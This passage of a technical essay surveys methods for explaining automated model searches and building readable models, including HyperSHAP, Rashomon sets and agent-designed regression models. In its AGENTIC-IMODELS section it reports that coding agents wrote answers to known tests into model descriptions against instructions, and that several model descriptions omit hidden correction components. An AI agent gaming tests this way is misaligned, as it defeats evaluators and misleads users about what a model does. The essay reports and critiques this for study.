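Users often want to know why the tuned configuration beats the one they had before, rather than what causes variation across the whole space. Wever, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *HyperSHAP*, answer this with Shapley values, which come from game theory and are also the basis of SHAP. Here they divide a gain in performance among hyperparameters. Let $\lambda^0$ be the starting configuration and $\lambda^*$ the final one. For any group $S$ of hyperparameters, $\nu(S)$ is the validation score of a configuration that takes the group's values from $\lambda^*$ and all other values from $\lambda^0$. With $n$ hyperparameters, the credit of hyperparameter $i$ is

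$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{1}{n\binom{n-1}{|S|}} \left(\nu(S \cup \{i\}) - \nu(S)\right)$$

where $N$ is the set of all hyperparameters and $|S|$ is the number in the group. This is the average improvement from switching hyperparameter $i$ to its final value, over all the orders in which one could make the switches.

In the example, accuracy rises by 0.24, from 0.70 with the low learning rate and shallow trees to 0.94 with the high rate and deep trees. Raising the learning rate adds 0.10 if it changes first and 0.94 − 0.72 = 0.22 if it changes after depth, so its credit is the average, 0.16. Increasing depth adds 0.02 if it changes first and 0.14 if it changes second, so its credit is 0.08. The two credits add up to the whole gain. Depth's credit is larger than the 0.02 it adds alone because it includes half of the extra 0.12 that appears only when both hyperparameters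 change.

Wever and colleagues call this comparison of two configurations "ablation". They define a second measure, tunability, by letting $\nu(S)$ be the best score reachable by tuning only the hyperparameters in $S$. In the example, both measures give the same credits because the final configuration is also the best. If the bank had started with the high rate and deep trees, tuning could not have improved the score, so the tunability credits would all be zero, but the variance shares would still be 72%, 18% and 10%.

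Variance shares also depend on how many bad options someone put in the search space. Wever and colleagues give an invented example in which each of two hyperparameters adds one point to the score at its best option and nothing otherwise. If the first has two options, its variance is ½ × ½ = 0.25. If the second has ten, its variance is only 1/10 × 9/10 = 0.09, so it appears about a third as important, even though tuning either one is worth one point.

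In one experiment on a tuned transformer, the type of network behind language models, most of the improvement came from the initial learning rate when measured by ablation. When measured by tunability, the learning rate and the momentum (which carries part of each training step over into the next) were equally important and partly interchangeable. The optimiser had improved the learning rate, but it could have gained about as much from the momentum. An analyst who had tuned the learning rate by hand might have concluded that only the learning rate mattered.

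They also built two faulty optimisers, one that tuned each hyperparameter separately and one that could not tune the most important hyperparameter. Comparing each optimiser's results with the best available ones exposed both faults. In another test, they let an optimiser tune only the top two hyperparameters as ranked by either tunability or functional ANOVA. The pairs chosen by tunability led to higher accuracy. This suggests that the credits are useful for tuning, but it doesn't show that people understand them better.

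### Searches that also choose the algorithm

Most hyperparameters in an AutoML system exist only for some algorithms; a neural network, for example, has no tree depth. Suppose half the trials use random forests and all score 0.90, whatever their depth, while the other half use networks and score 0.80. If an analysis of the trials treats "no depth" as one more value of depth, depth appears to explain the whole difference, even though changing a forest's depth has no effect on its score.

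Baba, Ozaki and Watanabe (2026), in *Conditional PED-ANOVA*, show that existing methods make this kind of mistake. They separate the variance into two parts:

$$v = \mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{Var}(g \mid I)\right] + \operatorname{Var}\left(\mathbb{E}[g \mid I]\right)$$

Here $g$ is the average score of the better configurations that share a given value of the hyperparameter. $I$ is the situation that determines whether the hyperparameter exists and which values it may take. The first part is the variation within each situation, and the second is the variation between situations. Baba and colleagues keep only the first. In the example, the first part is zero and the second is 0.05² = 0.0025, so depth correctly gets no importance.

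Optuna, a popular tuning library, avoids this fault by leaving out every hyperparameter that does not appear with the same range of values in all trials. In a search across several algorithms, this excludes most of the hyperparameters an analyst would want to know about. HyperSHAP does not solve the problem either, since Wever and colleagues leave choosing an algorithm and its settings together, and designing whole pipelines, to later work.

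Nikitin and colleagues examine pipelines more directly, by removing a piece and measuring what happens. Their software, EVOSA, extends a system that evolves pipelines over many generations and represents each as a graph, in which the nodes are models or processing steps and the edges carry data between them. For node $i$ of pipeline $P$ it calculates

$$S_i = 1 - \frac{Q(P)}{Q(P \text{ without } i)}$$

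where $Q$ measures quality. If quality falls from 0.75 to 0.60 without a node, the index is 1 − 0.75/0.60 = −0.25, and the node is useful. If quality rises to 0.76, the index is slightly positive, and the pipeline is better off without the node. EVOSA also tries replacing nodes, and deleting or replacing edges, and it uses the results to simplify promising pipelines during the search. Such a test can find the useless steps that people noticed when they looked through finished pipelines in XAutoML. It can also miss some, because if two nodes do the same job, deleting either one changes little and both look useless.

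EVOSA predicted about as well as the original system, and its searches settled on a solution 19.5% faster on average. On the German credit table, the finished pipelines took 40% less time to make predictions. Across all 35 datasets, however, prediction time fell on 14, stayed the same on 2 and rose on 19. Counting only statistically significant changes, it fell on 5 and rose on 11. These figures don't support Nikitin and colleagues' claim, based on prediction time, that EVOSA produced simpler pipelines for most datasets. They also did not test whether people found the new pipelines easier to understand. The index helps explain what each step contributes, but the evidence that it makes pipelines simpler is weak.

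### Regions that the search neglected

The most serious technical objection to all these explanations is that a search concentrates on regions that look promising, so the surrogate's estimates for the rest are guesses. Lindauer and colleagues give the same warning about analysing search data across the whole space.

Suppose the search in the example never tried the low learning rate with deep trees. A surrogate that assumes the two effects add up would predict 0.70 + 0.94 − 0.80 = 0.84 for the missing combination, but the true accuracy is 0.72. With that one wrong value, depth appears to account for 66% of the variance and the learning rate for 34%, which reverses their order of importance. Real surrogates can represent interactions, but they also depend on assumptions where they have no data. The successful check by Hutter and colleagues on the topic program used a random sample of configurations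 instead of the log of a search, so it doesn't rule out this problem.

Moosbauer, Herbinger and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Hyperparameter Optimization via Partial Dependence Plots*, deal with the problem by measuring the surrogate's uncertainty. A partial dependence plot is a curve of the average predicted performance for each value of a hyperparameter. Unlike a variance share, it shows whether to raise or lower the value. If $x$ is the value in question and $r_1, \ldots, r_n$ are random combinations of the other hyperparameters, the height of the curve, $h(x)$, and the square of its uncertainty, $u(x)$, are

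$$h(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i} \mu(x, r_i), \qquad u(x)^2 \approx \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i} \sigma(x, r_i)^2$$

where $\mu$ is the surrogate's prediction for one configuration and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that prediction.

Suppose the surrogate's standard deviation is 0.01 for the three combinations the search tried and 0.09 for the one it didn't. At the low learning rate, the curve averages a fairly certain estimate with a very uncertain one. Its standard deviation is the square root of (0.01² + 0.09²)/2, or 0.064, which gives a 95% band of about 0.13 on either side. That band is too wide to support any conclusion about the learning rate. Moosbauer and colleagues therefore divide the space into regions with similar uncertainty and draw a separate curve for each. For shallow trees, the band shrinks to about 0.02 on either side. For deep trees, it is equally narrow at the high learning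 rate, where the best configuration lies, but remains very wide at the low one.

They tested this on neural networks for 35 datasets, with searches of 200 trials each, and used a statistical model of 2,000 random configurations per dataset as the truth. In the region around the best configuration, the bands were 31% to 52% narrower on average than for the whole space, depending on the hyperparameter, and the curves also matched the truth better. On a dataset called *shuttle*, the curve for the whole space showed error rising with the maximum number of units in a layer, when it actually fell. A user who trusted that curve would have made the network smaller, which would have increased its error. After six divisions, the curve for the best region was reliable. In tests on an artificial function, however, some of the most unevenly sampled searches gave regional curves that fitted the truth slightly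 worse than the overall one.

The length of the log also matters, because early explanations of a search can be wrong even when later ones are sound. Wever and colleagues tracked an optimiser's surrogate model over a run of about 6,000 trials. It identified the most important hyperparameters early but needed many more trials to learn how they interact. *Dynamic Hyperparameter Importance for Efficient Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) describes a search that uses importance scores as it runs to stop varying hyperparameters that seem unimportant. Versions that began doing this after a third of the trials did best, and those that began immediately fell behind.

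Error bands and regional curves show users where an explanation is reliable, but they don't supply the missing information. The head of credit may be asking about such a gap, because a search can abandon logistic regression after a few poor trials. In that case the bank can run more trials of logistic regression and add them to the log. It could also test an analyst's rejected ideas, but only if somebody had recorded them.

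### Which hyperparameter mattered, and why

These methods can show that tree depth was responsible for a third of the gain, but not why deep trees are useful for loan data. *Symbolic Explanations for Hyperparameter Optimization* (Segel, Graf and colleagues, 2023) uses symbolic regression, which searches for an equation that fits the data, to turn a log into an explicit formula for performance. Even an exact formula would show only how the score changes with each hyperparameter, and somebody would still have to explain why.

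A person who knows the subject can sometimes explain the result of a search after seeing it. Hutter and colleagues analysed SPEAR, a program that solves logic problems by assigning values to variables in turn. For problems from software verification, the best rule was to take the variables in the order they were created, and one of the worst was the reverse order. SPEAR's developer had not known which would work better. The search log did not contain the reason, but the result helped him realise that the software generating these problems created the important variables first.

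The importance of tree depth can also be informative. *Hyperparameter Importance for Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) points out that a tree's maximum depth should matter when the inputs interact and hardly at all when their effects add up. A tree with a single split uses only one input, so a boosted model made of such trees is additive. If the log shows that single-split trees predict loan defaults as well as deep ones, the bank has a good reason to try an additive model that its loan officers can read. If deep trees do much better, interactions among the inputs are a likely cause, and an analyst can look for them. The analyst can't tell from the log which inputs interact, because it contains scores and settings but no information about individual loans.

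People who tune by hand may also have no reason for the settings they choose and may invent one afterwards, as Gencoglu and colleagues complain. An honest record that the chosen depth scored best is more useful to the head of credit than an invented reason, though a true reason would be more useful still.

### Getting the log and reading it

A bank benefits from a recorded search only if it can see the log. Some vendors hide most of the search, as the complaints about commercial tools show. Nikitin and colleagues compared only open-source systems because outsiders can't directly assess the internal structure of proprietary ones. Some products do export their trials, and a bank can choose one of those. If no such product is an option, the bank could run an open-source search on the same data. That would show which options work well there, but not why the vendor's program made its choice.

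Inspecting a recorded search requires someone to read its log. Wang, Ming and colleagues (2019) built *ATMSeer*, a tool that displays a search at three levels: algorithms, versions of each algorithm, and numerical hyperparameters. They asked 13 graduate students, who knew some machine learning but had never used AutoML, eight questions each about a search of 200 models. Most were about facts such as which algorithm the search had tried most often. The students answered 99 of the 104 questions correctly. Four of the five wrong or missing answers concerned numerical hyperparameters, and only 7 of the 13 students had opened that level. The results show that people with some training can find facts in a log with a suitable display, but not that they can explain the search's choice or that a loan officer could do as well.

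Experts got more out of the same tool. One used it to choose a model for detecting bladder cancer from 559 patient records. The ten best models came from four algorithms and scored almost the same, between 0.936 and 0.939. The expert chose the nearest-neighbour method, which classifies a patient by the most similar known cases, because most of its versions had scored well. This was a better reason than a lead of a few thousandths, and the expert could see it only because the record included the weaker trials.

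The experts also found faults in the search itself. In one log, the program had tried neural networks far more often than a type of tree ensemble whose best score was similar. The program allocated trials to each version of an algorithm separately, so algorithms with few versions got fewer trials. In another case, it had tried two versions of an algorithm 27 and 26 times, although one was clearly more reliable, because it compared versions only by their five best results. An analyst may well have a similar bias towards a favourite algorithm, but without a list of trials nobody could count how often the analyst tried it without good reason.

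Larger logs are harder to read. Wang and colleagues' display can handle a little over 1,000 models. Longer searches require summaries, which the reader must choose among. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) lists eight prominent methods just for measuring hyperparameter importance. Two correct methods can give different numbers because they measure different things, as the small example of learning rate and depth shows. An auditor therefore needs to know what the bank's chart measures, as well as the values it shows.

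The log also covers only what happened after the search began, so it doesn't show why somebody chose the metric, left an algorithm off the list or discarded part of the data. People may also change these choices between runs. In one of Wang and colleagues' case studies, an expert stopped a search after 150 models, restricted it to one algorithm, and later narrowed the range of a hyperparameter. The score rose from 0.887 to 0.922, which none of 20 unattended searches of 250 models reached. The expert's two restrictions made the difference. Unless the bank records such decisions and the reasons for them, the most important choices will be as undocumented as they were in handwork, even if the log of the search is complete.

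## The view that the type of model matters more than who or what designed it

On the third view, a bank should worry less about who or what built a model and more about what type of model it is. A logistic regression with given weights is equally easy to read whether an analyst, a search program or an agent found the weights. With a boosted ensemble, a loan officer can't tell how the model used an applicant's income, even with a complete log of the search that produced it.

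Proponents of this view argue that post-hoc explanations are unreliable. An explanation simple enough to follow must differ from a complex model in some cases, so a bank that relies on such explanations will sometimes give applicants the wrong reasons. If a readable model predicts as well, the bank can use it without losing accuracy and has no black box to explain. Automating the design changes little, because a search program can also choose among readable models.

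This argument depends on that condition. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, claims that it holds for most tables of data with noisy outcomes. Outcomes are noisy when the same inputs can lead to different results, as when two borrowers have identical records and only one defaults. Rudin does not extend the claim to recognising objects in images, where the image determines the answer and very complex networks do best.

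The statistician Leo Breiman argued in 2001 that accurate models generally have to be complex. Rudin replies that the simple models Breiman had in mind were too weak. They were linear models and decision trees built by CART, a 1984 program that Breiman helped to write. A linear model, unlike an additive one, can't represent a risk that falls with age and then levels off. CART chooses splits by rules of thumb and never optimises the tree as a whole.

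A program that looks only one step ahead can miss an accurate tree. Suppose borrowers default when a loan is either large or short, but not both. If all four combinations of size and length are equally common, half of the large loans default, as do half of the small, short and long ones. Neither splitting by size nor splitting by length reduces the error by itself, so the program has no reason to choose either. A program that optimises the whole tree finds the one with four end points that predicts every loan correctly. Rudin reports that current programs find accurate small trees in seconds or minutes, even for large datasets. The search therefore matters for readable models too, and a good one can make them more competitive.

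A readable model can also improve accuracy. From 2007, Rudin's team predicted manhole fires and explosions in New York from dispatchers' typed notes and electrical records that went back to the 1880s. Boosting and other complex methods did no better than logistic regression. The power company's engineers could discuss the regression models, and their comments helped the team correct the data and refine the problem. This is Rudin's own account of one project, so it shows only that such gains are possible.

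### Many models with nearly the same error

Rudin's main reason for expecting accurate, readable models is what Breiman called the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four characters describe the same crimes differently. Many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as

$$R(\varepsilon) = \{\, f \in \mathcal{F} : \hat{L}(f) \le \hat{L}(\hat{f}) + \varepsilon \,\}$$

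Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the collection of models under consideration, $\hat{L}(f)$ is the loss of model $f$ on the training data, $\hat{f}$ is the model with the lowest loss, and $\varepsilon$ is the extra loss allowed. If the best model gets 24% of loans wrong and $\varepsilon$ is one percentage point, the Rashomon set contains every model that gets at most 25% wrong. The Rashomon ratio is the share of $\mathcal{F}$ in the set.

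When more models are nearly best, a simple one is more likely to be among them. If a share $r$ of all models is nearly best, and the $m$ simple models are a random selection of all models, the chance that at least one simple model is nearly best is about $1-(1-r)^m$. With 459 simple models, that chance is 99% if $r$ is 1%, but only 4.5% if $r$ is 0.01%. Semenova and colleagues concede that the example is artificial, since nobody selects simple models at random.

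Their more realistic argument uses distances between models. Suppose that for every good complex model there is a simple one whose predicted probabilities differ by at most 0.02. If the loss is the average gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, the simple model's loss is at most 0.02 higher. The simple counterpart of the best complex model then belongs to the set whenever $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.02. A larger set can contain a greater number of complex models that lie far apart, and each adds its own simple counterpart.

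Both assumptions in this argument can fail. The simple models may all be far from the good ones, as straight lines are if the true risk is U-shaped. The loss may also change sharply when predictions change slightly. If the bank counts wrong decisions and refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 50%, a change from 49% to 51% reverses a decision. When many applicants are close to the cut-off, two models with almost identical probabilities can have quite different error rates. Semenova and colleagues say that most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice, so a large Rashomon set suggests, but does not guarantee, that a simple model can be accurate.

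*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) explains why noisy data should lead to large sets of models that perform nearly equally well. Noise makes a model's loss vary more from one sample to another, so complex models do worse on new data. The analyst then switches to a simpler class, in which a larger share of the models perform nearly as well as the best one. According to *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), this happens even if a complex process generated the data, because the analyst still has to avoid fitting the noise.

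One of these steps is a decision by the analyst, which an AutoML system may make differently. It can average many complex models, which also makes predictions steadier but produces a model that a person cannot read. The last step compares models only with the best model in their own class, which may be poor. In *CASHomon Sets*, Ewald, Binder and colleagues (2026) collected the near-best small decision trees for Monk 2, an artificial logic problem. Some of these trees did worse on test data than a constant guess, while a neural network solved the problem perfectly.

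Ewald and colleagues therefore extended the Rashomon set to searches that cover several types of model, as AutoML searches do. They counted a model as near-best if its error was within 5% of the lowest error that any type achieved. The table shows how many near-best models their search found on seven of their nine tasks.

| Task | Linear or logistic regression | Decision trees | Support vector machines | Neural networks | Boosted trees |
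|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 61 | 0 | 135 | 7 | 154 |
| FICO credit | 33 | 10 | 6 | 2 | 288 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 40 | 2 | 0 | 9 | 297 |
| Breast cancer | 234 | 0 | 0 | 130 | 0 |
| Bike sharing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 346 |
| Car evaluation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Monk 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

On both credit tables, a bank could have used a logistic regression with almost no loss of accuracy. For German credit, Ewald and colleagues mark a logistic regression as the best model, although a remark in their text implies that the best model was a boosted one. Monk 2, where only neural networks qualified, follows a fixed rule without noise, which fits Rudin's condition. The results for bike sharing are less clear. A readable model may have been possible there, but the candidates did not include additive models such as the explainable boosting machine.

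Semenova and colleagues suggest running several standard methods before searching for a readable model. If the methods all score about the same without overfitting, the Rashomon set may be large, and the search is worth doing. An ordinary AutoML run already lists these scores on its leaderboard. A program can also search for readable models, but this can be harder than searching for opaque ones, because finding the best small tree or rule list is often an NP-hard problem, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

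A large set of near-best models also makes it harder to draw conclusions from the chosen one, because equally accurate models may reach their predictions differently. In the reoffending data, Ewald and colleagues measured how much each near-best model depended on each input, on a scale where the model's most important input scores 1. One input about earlier offences scored close to 0 or close to 1 in most of the small trees, but mostly between 0.25 and 0.6 in the mixed set. An auditor can see how a readable model reaches its own predictions, but can't conclude from it what causes people to reoffend. Rudin recommends separate methods for questions about causes.

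### Building the preference into a search

Most AutoML tools have left the type of model open and explained the resulting model afterwards. *Interpretable by Design* (Assolin, Feitosa and colleagues, 2025) surveys earlier systems, whose interpretability features are mostly feature importance, SHAP and LIME. A designer who wants a readable model can instead change the search in one of three ways.

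The simplest way to get a readable model from AutoML is to shorten the list of algorithms it searches. In the standard formula, this means removing the opaque members of $\mathcal{A}$. The biomedical researcher who restricted a search to elastic net did this. But a type of model can include both readable and unreadable members, and a decision tree with 500 end points is too large to read.

A designer can also cap complexity, for example by allowing trees at most eight end points. In a boosted model, limiting each tree to two levels of splits rules out interactions among three or more inputs, because a case passes through at most two splits in each tree. A less strict method adds a penalty to a tree's error for each end point. Suppose one tree has 8 end points and an error of 26%, and another has 30 and an error of 25%. With a penalty of 0.1 percentage points per end point, the totals are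 26.8% and 28%, and the search chooses the smaller tree. With a penalty of 0.01 points, the totals are 26.08% and 25.3%, and it chooses the larger one. But someone has to set the cap or the penalty before seeing how much it will reduce accuracy.

The third way avoids this by treating accuracy and simplicity as separate goals and returning several models. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. The models that no other model dominates form the Pareto front, and a person looks at them before choosing one.

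### Counting features, interactions and changes of direction

Schneider, Bischl and Thomas (2023), in *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models*, built such a search. It minimises prediction error together with three measures of complexity. For a table with $p$ features, they are

$$NF = \frac{\text{features used}}{p}, \qquad NI = \frac{\text{interacting pairs}}{p(p-1)/2}, \qquad NNM = \frac{\text{non-monotone features}}{p}$$

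A model uses a feature if changing that feature can change the prediction. Two features $j$ and $k$ do not interact if the prediction can be written as a sum $f_{-j} + f_{-k}$, where $f_{-j}$ does not depend on feature $j$ and $f_{-k}$ does not depend on feature $k$. A feature is monotone if increasing it never lowers the prediction, or never raises the prediction.

Suppose a bank records four features of each loan application: the loan amount, the length of the loan, the applicant's age and the account balance. Its model multiplies the amount by the length, adds a U-shaped curve for age and ignores the balance. The model uses three of the four features, so $NF$ is 0.75. One of the six possible pairs of features interacts, so $NI$ is about 0.17. Only age has a non-monotone effect, so $NNM$ is 0.25.

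Standard settings such as tree depth affect these measures only indirectly, so Schneider and colleagues let the search sort the features into groups. The model must ignore the features in one group. Features in any other group may interact with each other but not with features outside it, and a setting for each group determines whether their effects must be monotone. The search starts with 100 candidates, built partly from quick tests of the data. It creates new candidates by inserting groups from one into another and moving features between groups at random, then keeps those closest to the front.

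One of their tasks was to predict days with high ozone from 72 measurements. The table compares four of the 16 models that the search returned with three models tuned only for accuracy. It converts shares of features and pairs to approximate numbers.

| Model | AUC | Features | Interacting pairs | Non-monotone features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the search | 0.802 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| From the search | 0.878 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
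| From the search | 0.895 | 32 | 0 | 25 |
| From the search | 0.906 | 31 | 380 | 31 |
| Elastic net | 0.894 | 57 | 0 | 0 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.902 | 72 | 20 | 72 |
| XGBoost | 0.915 | 72 | 2,556 | 72 |

A person could read the model with five features in a minute. It ranks a random high-ozone day above a random normal one 87.8% of the time, compared with 91.5% for XGBoost, and the user can decide whether the difference matters. Small differences among the 16 models on the Pareto front mean less. For four of them, another of the 16 is better on at least three of the four goals and worse on none. This can happen because the search selected the models by cross-validation, while the published scores come from separate test data.

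Across 20 classification tasks, Schneider and colleagues compared the range of trade-offs that each method covered. On every task, their search did better on average than the explainable boosting machine, elastic net, a random forest and XGBoost combined. But each of these four rivals contributed only one model, which gave a large advantage to a method that returns a whole front. The search also dominated 46% of the explainable boosting machines. That figure depends partly on the decision to treat every feature of those machines as non-monotone, even if its curve only rose, because the software could not guarantee monotonicity.

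Even the best models from the search can be simpler than XGBoost and still hard to read. On a task with 308 features, the most accurate ones averaged an AUC of 0.860, against 0.864 for XGBoost. They used only 29% of the features and 11% of the possible interactions, but that still leaves about 90 features and 5,200 interacting pairs. Schneider and colleagues say that a model that scores low on these measures may still be complex, and that experts have to check whether its groups of features make sense.

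This work dates from 2023, and later research has partly departed from it. Ewald and colleagues' 2026 method covers more types of model, but it can favour readable ones only if the user first excludes the others. Another recent project replaced the counts with a test of reading.

### An agent that designs models for language models to read

Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) argue in *AGENTIC-IMODELS* that models should be readable to agents, because agents increasingly do data analysis. They had coding agents invent new kinds of regression models, which are models that predict a number. In each run, Claude Code or Codex repeatedly rewrote one Python file containing a model's code, including the code that prints a description of the fitted model. After each change, a program measured the model's accuracy and readability, and the agent used the results to decide what to try next. Nine runs produced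 467 working models.

To measure accuracy, the program ranked the models by their error on each of 65 datasets, averaged the ranks and scaled them so that lower is better. To measure readability, it fitted each model to invented data and gave the model's printed description to the language model GPT-4o with a question. If the description was $y = 2.98x_0 + 1.97x_1 + 0.03x_2 + 0.01$, the question might be what the model predicts when $x_0$ is 2 and the other inputs are 0, and the right answer would be 5.97. Other questions were about which inputs matter, what happens when an input changes, and which input value would produce a given prediction. The agents worked with 43 such tests, and Singh and colleagues kept another 157 for the final scores.

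Among 16 existing methods, the more accurate ones tended to be less readable. The most accurate was TabPFN, a large neural network trained in advance to predict from tables. It had an error rank of 0.16 (lower is better) but passed only 17% of the held-out tests. Ordinary linear regression passed 69%, but the most readable existing methods had error ranks between 0.60 and 0.82. HingeEBM, an invented model, seemed to be both accurate and readable, with an error rank of 0.19 and a pass rate of 71%.

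The new models also helped agents analyse data. Singh and colleagues gave ten of the models to four agents, which answered research questions about 13 datasets. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 10 by comparing them with human experts' analyses. The weakest agent's average score rose from 4.4 to 7.5 (73%), and the strongest agent's rose from 8.1 to 8.7 (8%). When the researchers instead pointed agents to existing packages of interpretable models, the reported scores changed by less than 4%, so the gains did not come merely from recommending a package.

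The accuracy comparison has some ordinary weaknesses. The program cut every dataset to at most 1,000 rows and 50 features, so the results may not hold for larger tables. The existing methods ran on default settings, while the agents could revise their models dozens of times against the same 65 datasets. But the models from one run again offered better combinations of accuracy and readability than the existing methods on 16 other datasets, so it is unlikely that the agents had only adapted to the first 65. The ranks also don't show how large the errors were. Ranks of 0.16 and 0.19 correspond to about 77th and 92nd place among 483 models, but 15 places could mean a large difference in error or almost none.

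### What the printed description leaves out

HingeEBM has a more serious problem, because its description omits part of the model. HingeEBM first fits a sum of bent lines, then adds an explainable boosting machine to correct the predictions if enough of the variation remains unexplained. The description leaves out the boosting machine, shows each bent line as straight, and is headed "Ridge Regression", which is a different method.

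Singh and colleagues give an example in which the outcome rises by 1.5 for each unit of one input above zero, but by only 0.3 for each unit below zero. The description gives this input a single slope of 1.54. When the input is −2 and the others are 0, a reader using the description would predict −3.2, while the true relation gives −0.6. The hidden correction is meant to account for the change in slope. The description is therefore a post-hoc explanation presented as the model itself, and in this case it is unfaithful.

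HingeEBM could still pass most of the tests because many of them used data from simple formulas, for which the printed equation is nearly the whole model. On real tables, the hidden part can account for much more of the model's predictions. The rank of 0.19 may therefore depend heavily on the hidden part, which had little effect on the readability score.

Other invented models have the same feature:

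| Model | Error rank | Held-out tests passed | What the description leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| HingeEBM | 0.19 | 71% | An explainable boosting machine that corrects predictions |
| HybridGAM | 0.29 | 68% | A random forest that corrects predictions |
| DualPathSparseSymbolic | 0.29 | 71% | A blend of tree ensembles and ridge regression that predicts batches of cases |
| TeacherStudentRuleSpline | 0.36 | 80% | Boosted trees that predict batches of cases |
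| HingeGAM | 0.49 | 78% | Small bends in nearly straight curves |
| TinyDTDepth2 | 0.59 | 71% | Nothing reported (a tree with four end points) |

Of the ten models that Singh and colleagues highlight, four of the five most accurate make predictions using something their descriptions leave out. The five less accurate ones have ranks between 0.48 and 0.62. HingeGAM still improves on linear regression in both respects, so the agents did find better readable models. But the evidence that a readable model can nearly match TabPFN comes from models whose descriptions are incomplete. The higher scores in data analysis don't establish this either, because a simplified equation can help an agent answer an expert's question without matching the model's predictions.

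This often happens when a search optimises a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real goal, because the search improves the proxy by any means the rules allow. Some agents went further and wrote answers to the 43 known tests into the printed descriptions, despite instructions not to. Those models' scores fell sharply on the held-out tests, which exposed the problem. But a hidden correction can pass new tests of the same kind. A better check would run the printed description as a program on real data and compare its output with the model's predictions.

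Counts of features and interactions are proxies too, and they depend on which part of the pipeline the program examines. Suppose the final model fits a U-shaped curve to a principal component. A program that looks only at that model counts one feature and no interactions, although every pair of the original columns combined in the component interacts. A program using Schneider and colleagues' definitions counts these columns and interactions only if it applies the definitions to the whole pipeline, starting from the original columns.

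### Readable to whom

A model that a language model can read may still be hard for a person to read, and the reverse is also true. The explainable boosting machine passed 49% of the held-out tests when GPT-4o answered the questions. In another check, with the newer GPT-5.4, it scored close to zero. People can read its curves on a plot, but the language models saw only text, which grows longer with the data. An equation with 15 weights has the opposite problem, since a program can evaluate it instantly but few people could do so in their heads.

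The choice of language model as reader affected both the models' scores and which models the search produced. HingeEBM's score fell to 50% with GPT-5.4, which more often declined to answer when the description lacked the necessary information. GPT-4o sometimes guessed, and some of its guesses were right. When Singh and colleagues repeated the whole search with GPT-5.4 as the reader, the agent produced simpler designs, including many regularised linear models. The best of these passed 73% of the tests, only slightly more than the 69% for ordinary linear regression.

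Rudin has human readers in mind and calls a model simple if it fits on an index card or a sheet of paper. HingeEBM's description would fit on a card, although the whole model might not. Neither Schneider and colleagues nor Singh and colleagues asked people to read the models their searches produced. A bank that wants its loan officers to understand a model would have to test whether they do. If the bank lets an agent read the model for them, it would also have to check the agent's explanation.

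## Are networks found by search harder to inspect than hand-built ones?

The idea that automation makes models harder to understand is most plausible for neural networks, because a search can connect layers in ways no engineer would have chosen. The researcher who studied a network found by search and had "no idea what it's doing" was reacting to such a layout. But people can seldom say what a hand-built network is doing either, so one puzzling layout doesn't show that search makes networks harder to understand.

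A fair test would compare searched and hand-built networks of equal accuracy and size, trained on the same data in the same way and scored on the same measure of interpretability. Without those controls, a low score might be due to a network's size or training rather than to how it was designed.

A suitable measure exists for networks that classify images. Each unit in such a network outputs a number, its activation, that depends on the image. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) tested how well people could predict a unit's response to new images after seeing 18 reference images for it. The unit's interpretability score is the share of correct answers, and guessing gives 50% because each question had two options. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine networks. However, the researchers chose the networks to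 study the effect of scale, not to compare hand-built networks with ones found by search.

A brief literature search found no study comparing searched and hand-built networks on this or a similar measure. The existing evidence is only indirect.

### A search that rewarded separate classes

In the closest experiment, now several years old, Carmichael, Moon and Jacobs (*Learning Interpretable Models Through Multi-Objective NAS*, 2021) built a search called XNAS that optimizes for both accuracy and a score they called "introspectability". Like the Pareto searches for simple tabular models, it returns a range of trade-offs between the two.

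The score measures how differently a network responds to different classes of image, such as cats and trucks. For each class $c$, the program feeds the network the validation images of that class, records the activations in every layer as one long list, and averages the lists. The result is the class's mean activation pattern, $\bar{\Phi}^{(c)}$. The score is the average distance between the patterns of two classes:

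$$\text{Introspectability} = \frac{1}{\binom{N}{2}} \sum_{c<k} D\left(\bar{\Phi}^{(c)}, \bar{\Phi}^{(k)}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of classes, $\binom{N}{2}$ is the number of pairs, and $D$ is the cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two patterns. Suppose a network has only two units, and its mean activations are (1, 0) for cats, (0.8, 0.6) for dogs and (0, 1) for trucks. The distance is 0.2 between cats and dogs, 1 between cats and trucks, and 0.4 between dogs and trucks, so the score is about 0.53. A network with the same pattern for all three classes would score 0. The reasoning is that a specialist can learn more from activations if each class has its own pattern.

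XNAS searched for a small block, or cell, that repeats within a fixed skeleton. Each of the cell's six connections has five options, which gives $5^6 = 15{,}625$ possible cells. The table shows the results for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes.

| Goals of the search | Best accuracy | Median accuracy | Highest score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 87.7% | 84.3% | 0.328 | 0.077 |
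| Accuracy and introspectability | 87.9% | 74.6% | 0.552 | 0.196 |
| Both, with training that also rewards the score | 87.7% | 74.2% | 0.654 | 0.249 |

When the score became a goal, the best accuracy stayed near 88%, but the median accuracy fell by about ten percentage points. The most accurate networks did not have the highest scores. Accurate networks had more convolutions, which slide small learned filters across the image, while high-scoring networks had more pooling layers, which average neighbouring values. Some networks scored well even though their predictions were no better than guesses. On MNIST, an easier dataset of handwritten digits, making the score a goal barely changed the median score (0.255 and 0.258).

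Carmichael and colleagues remark that this trade-off seems to contradict Rudin's view. But Rudin's claim is about different types of model on noisy tabular data, whereas XNAS compares deep networks from one search space on images.

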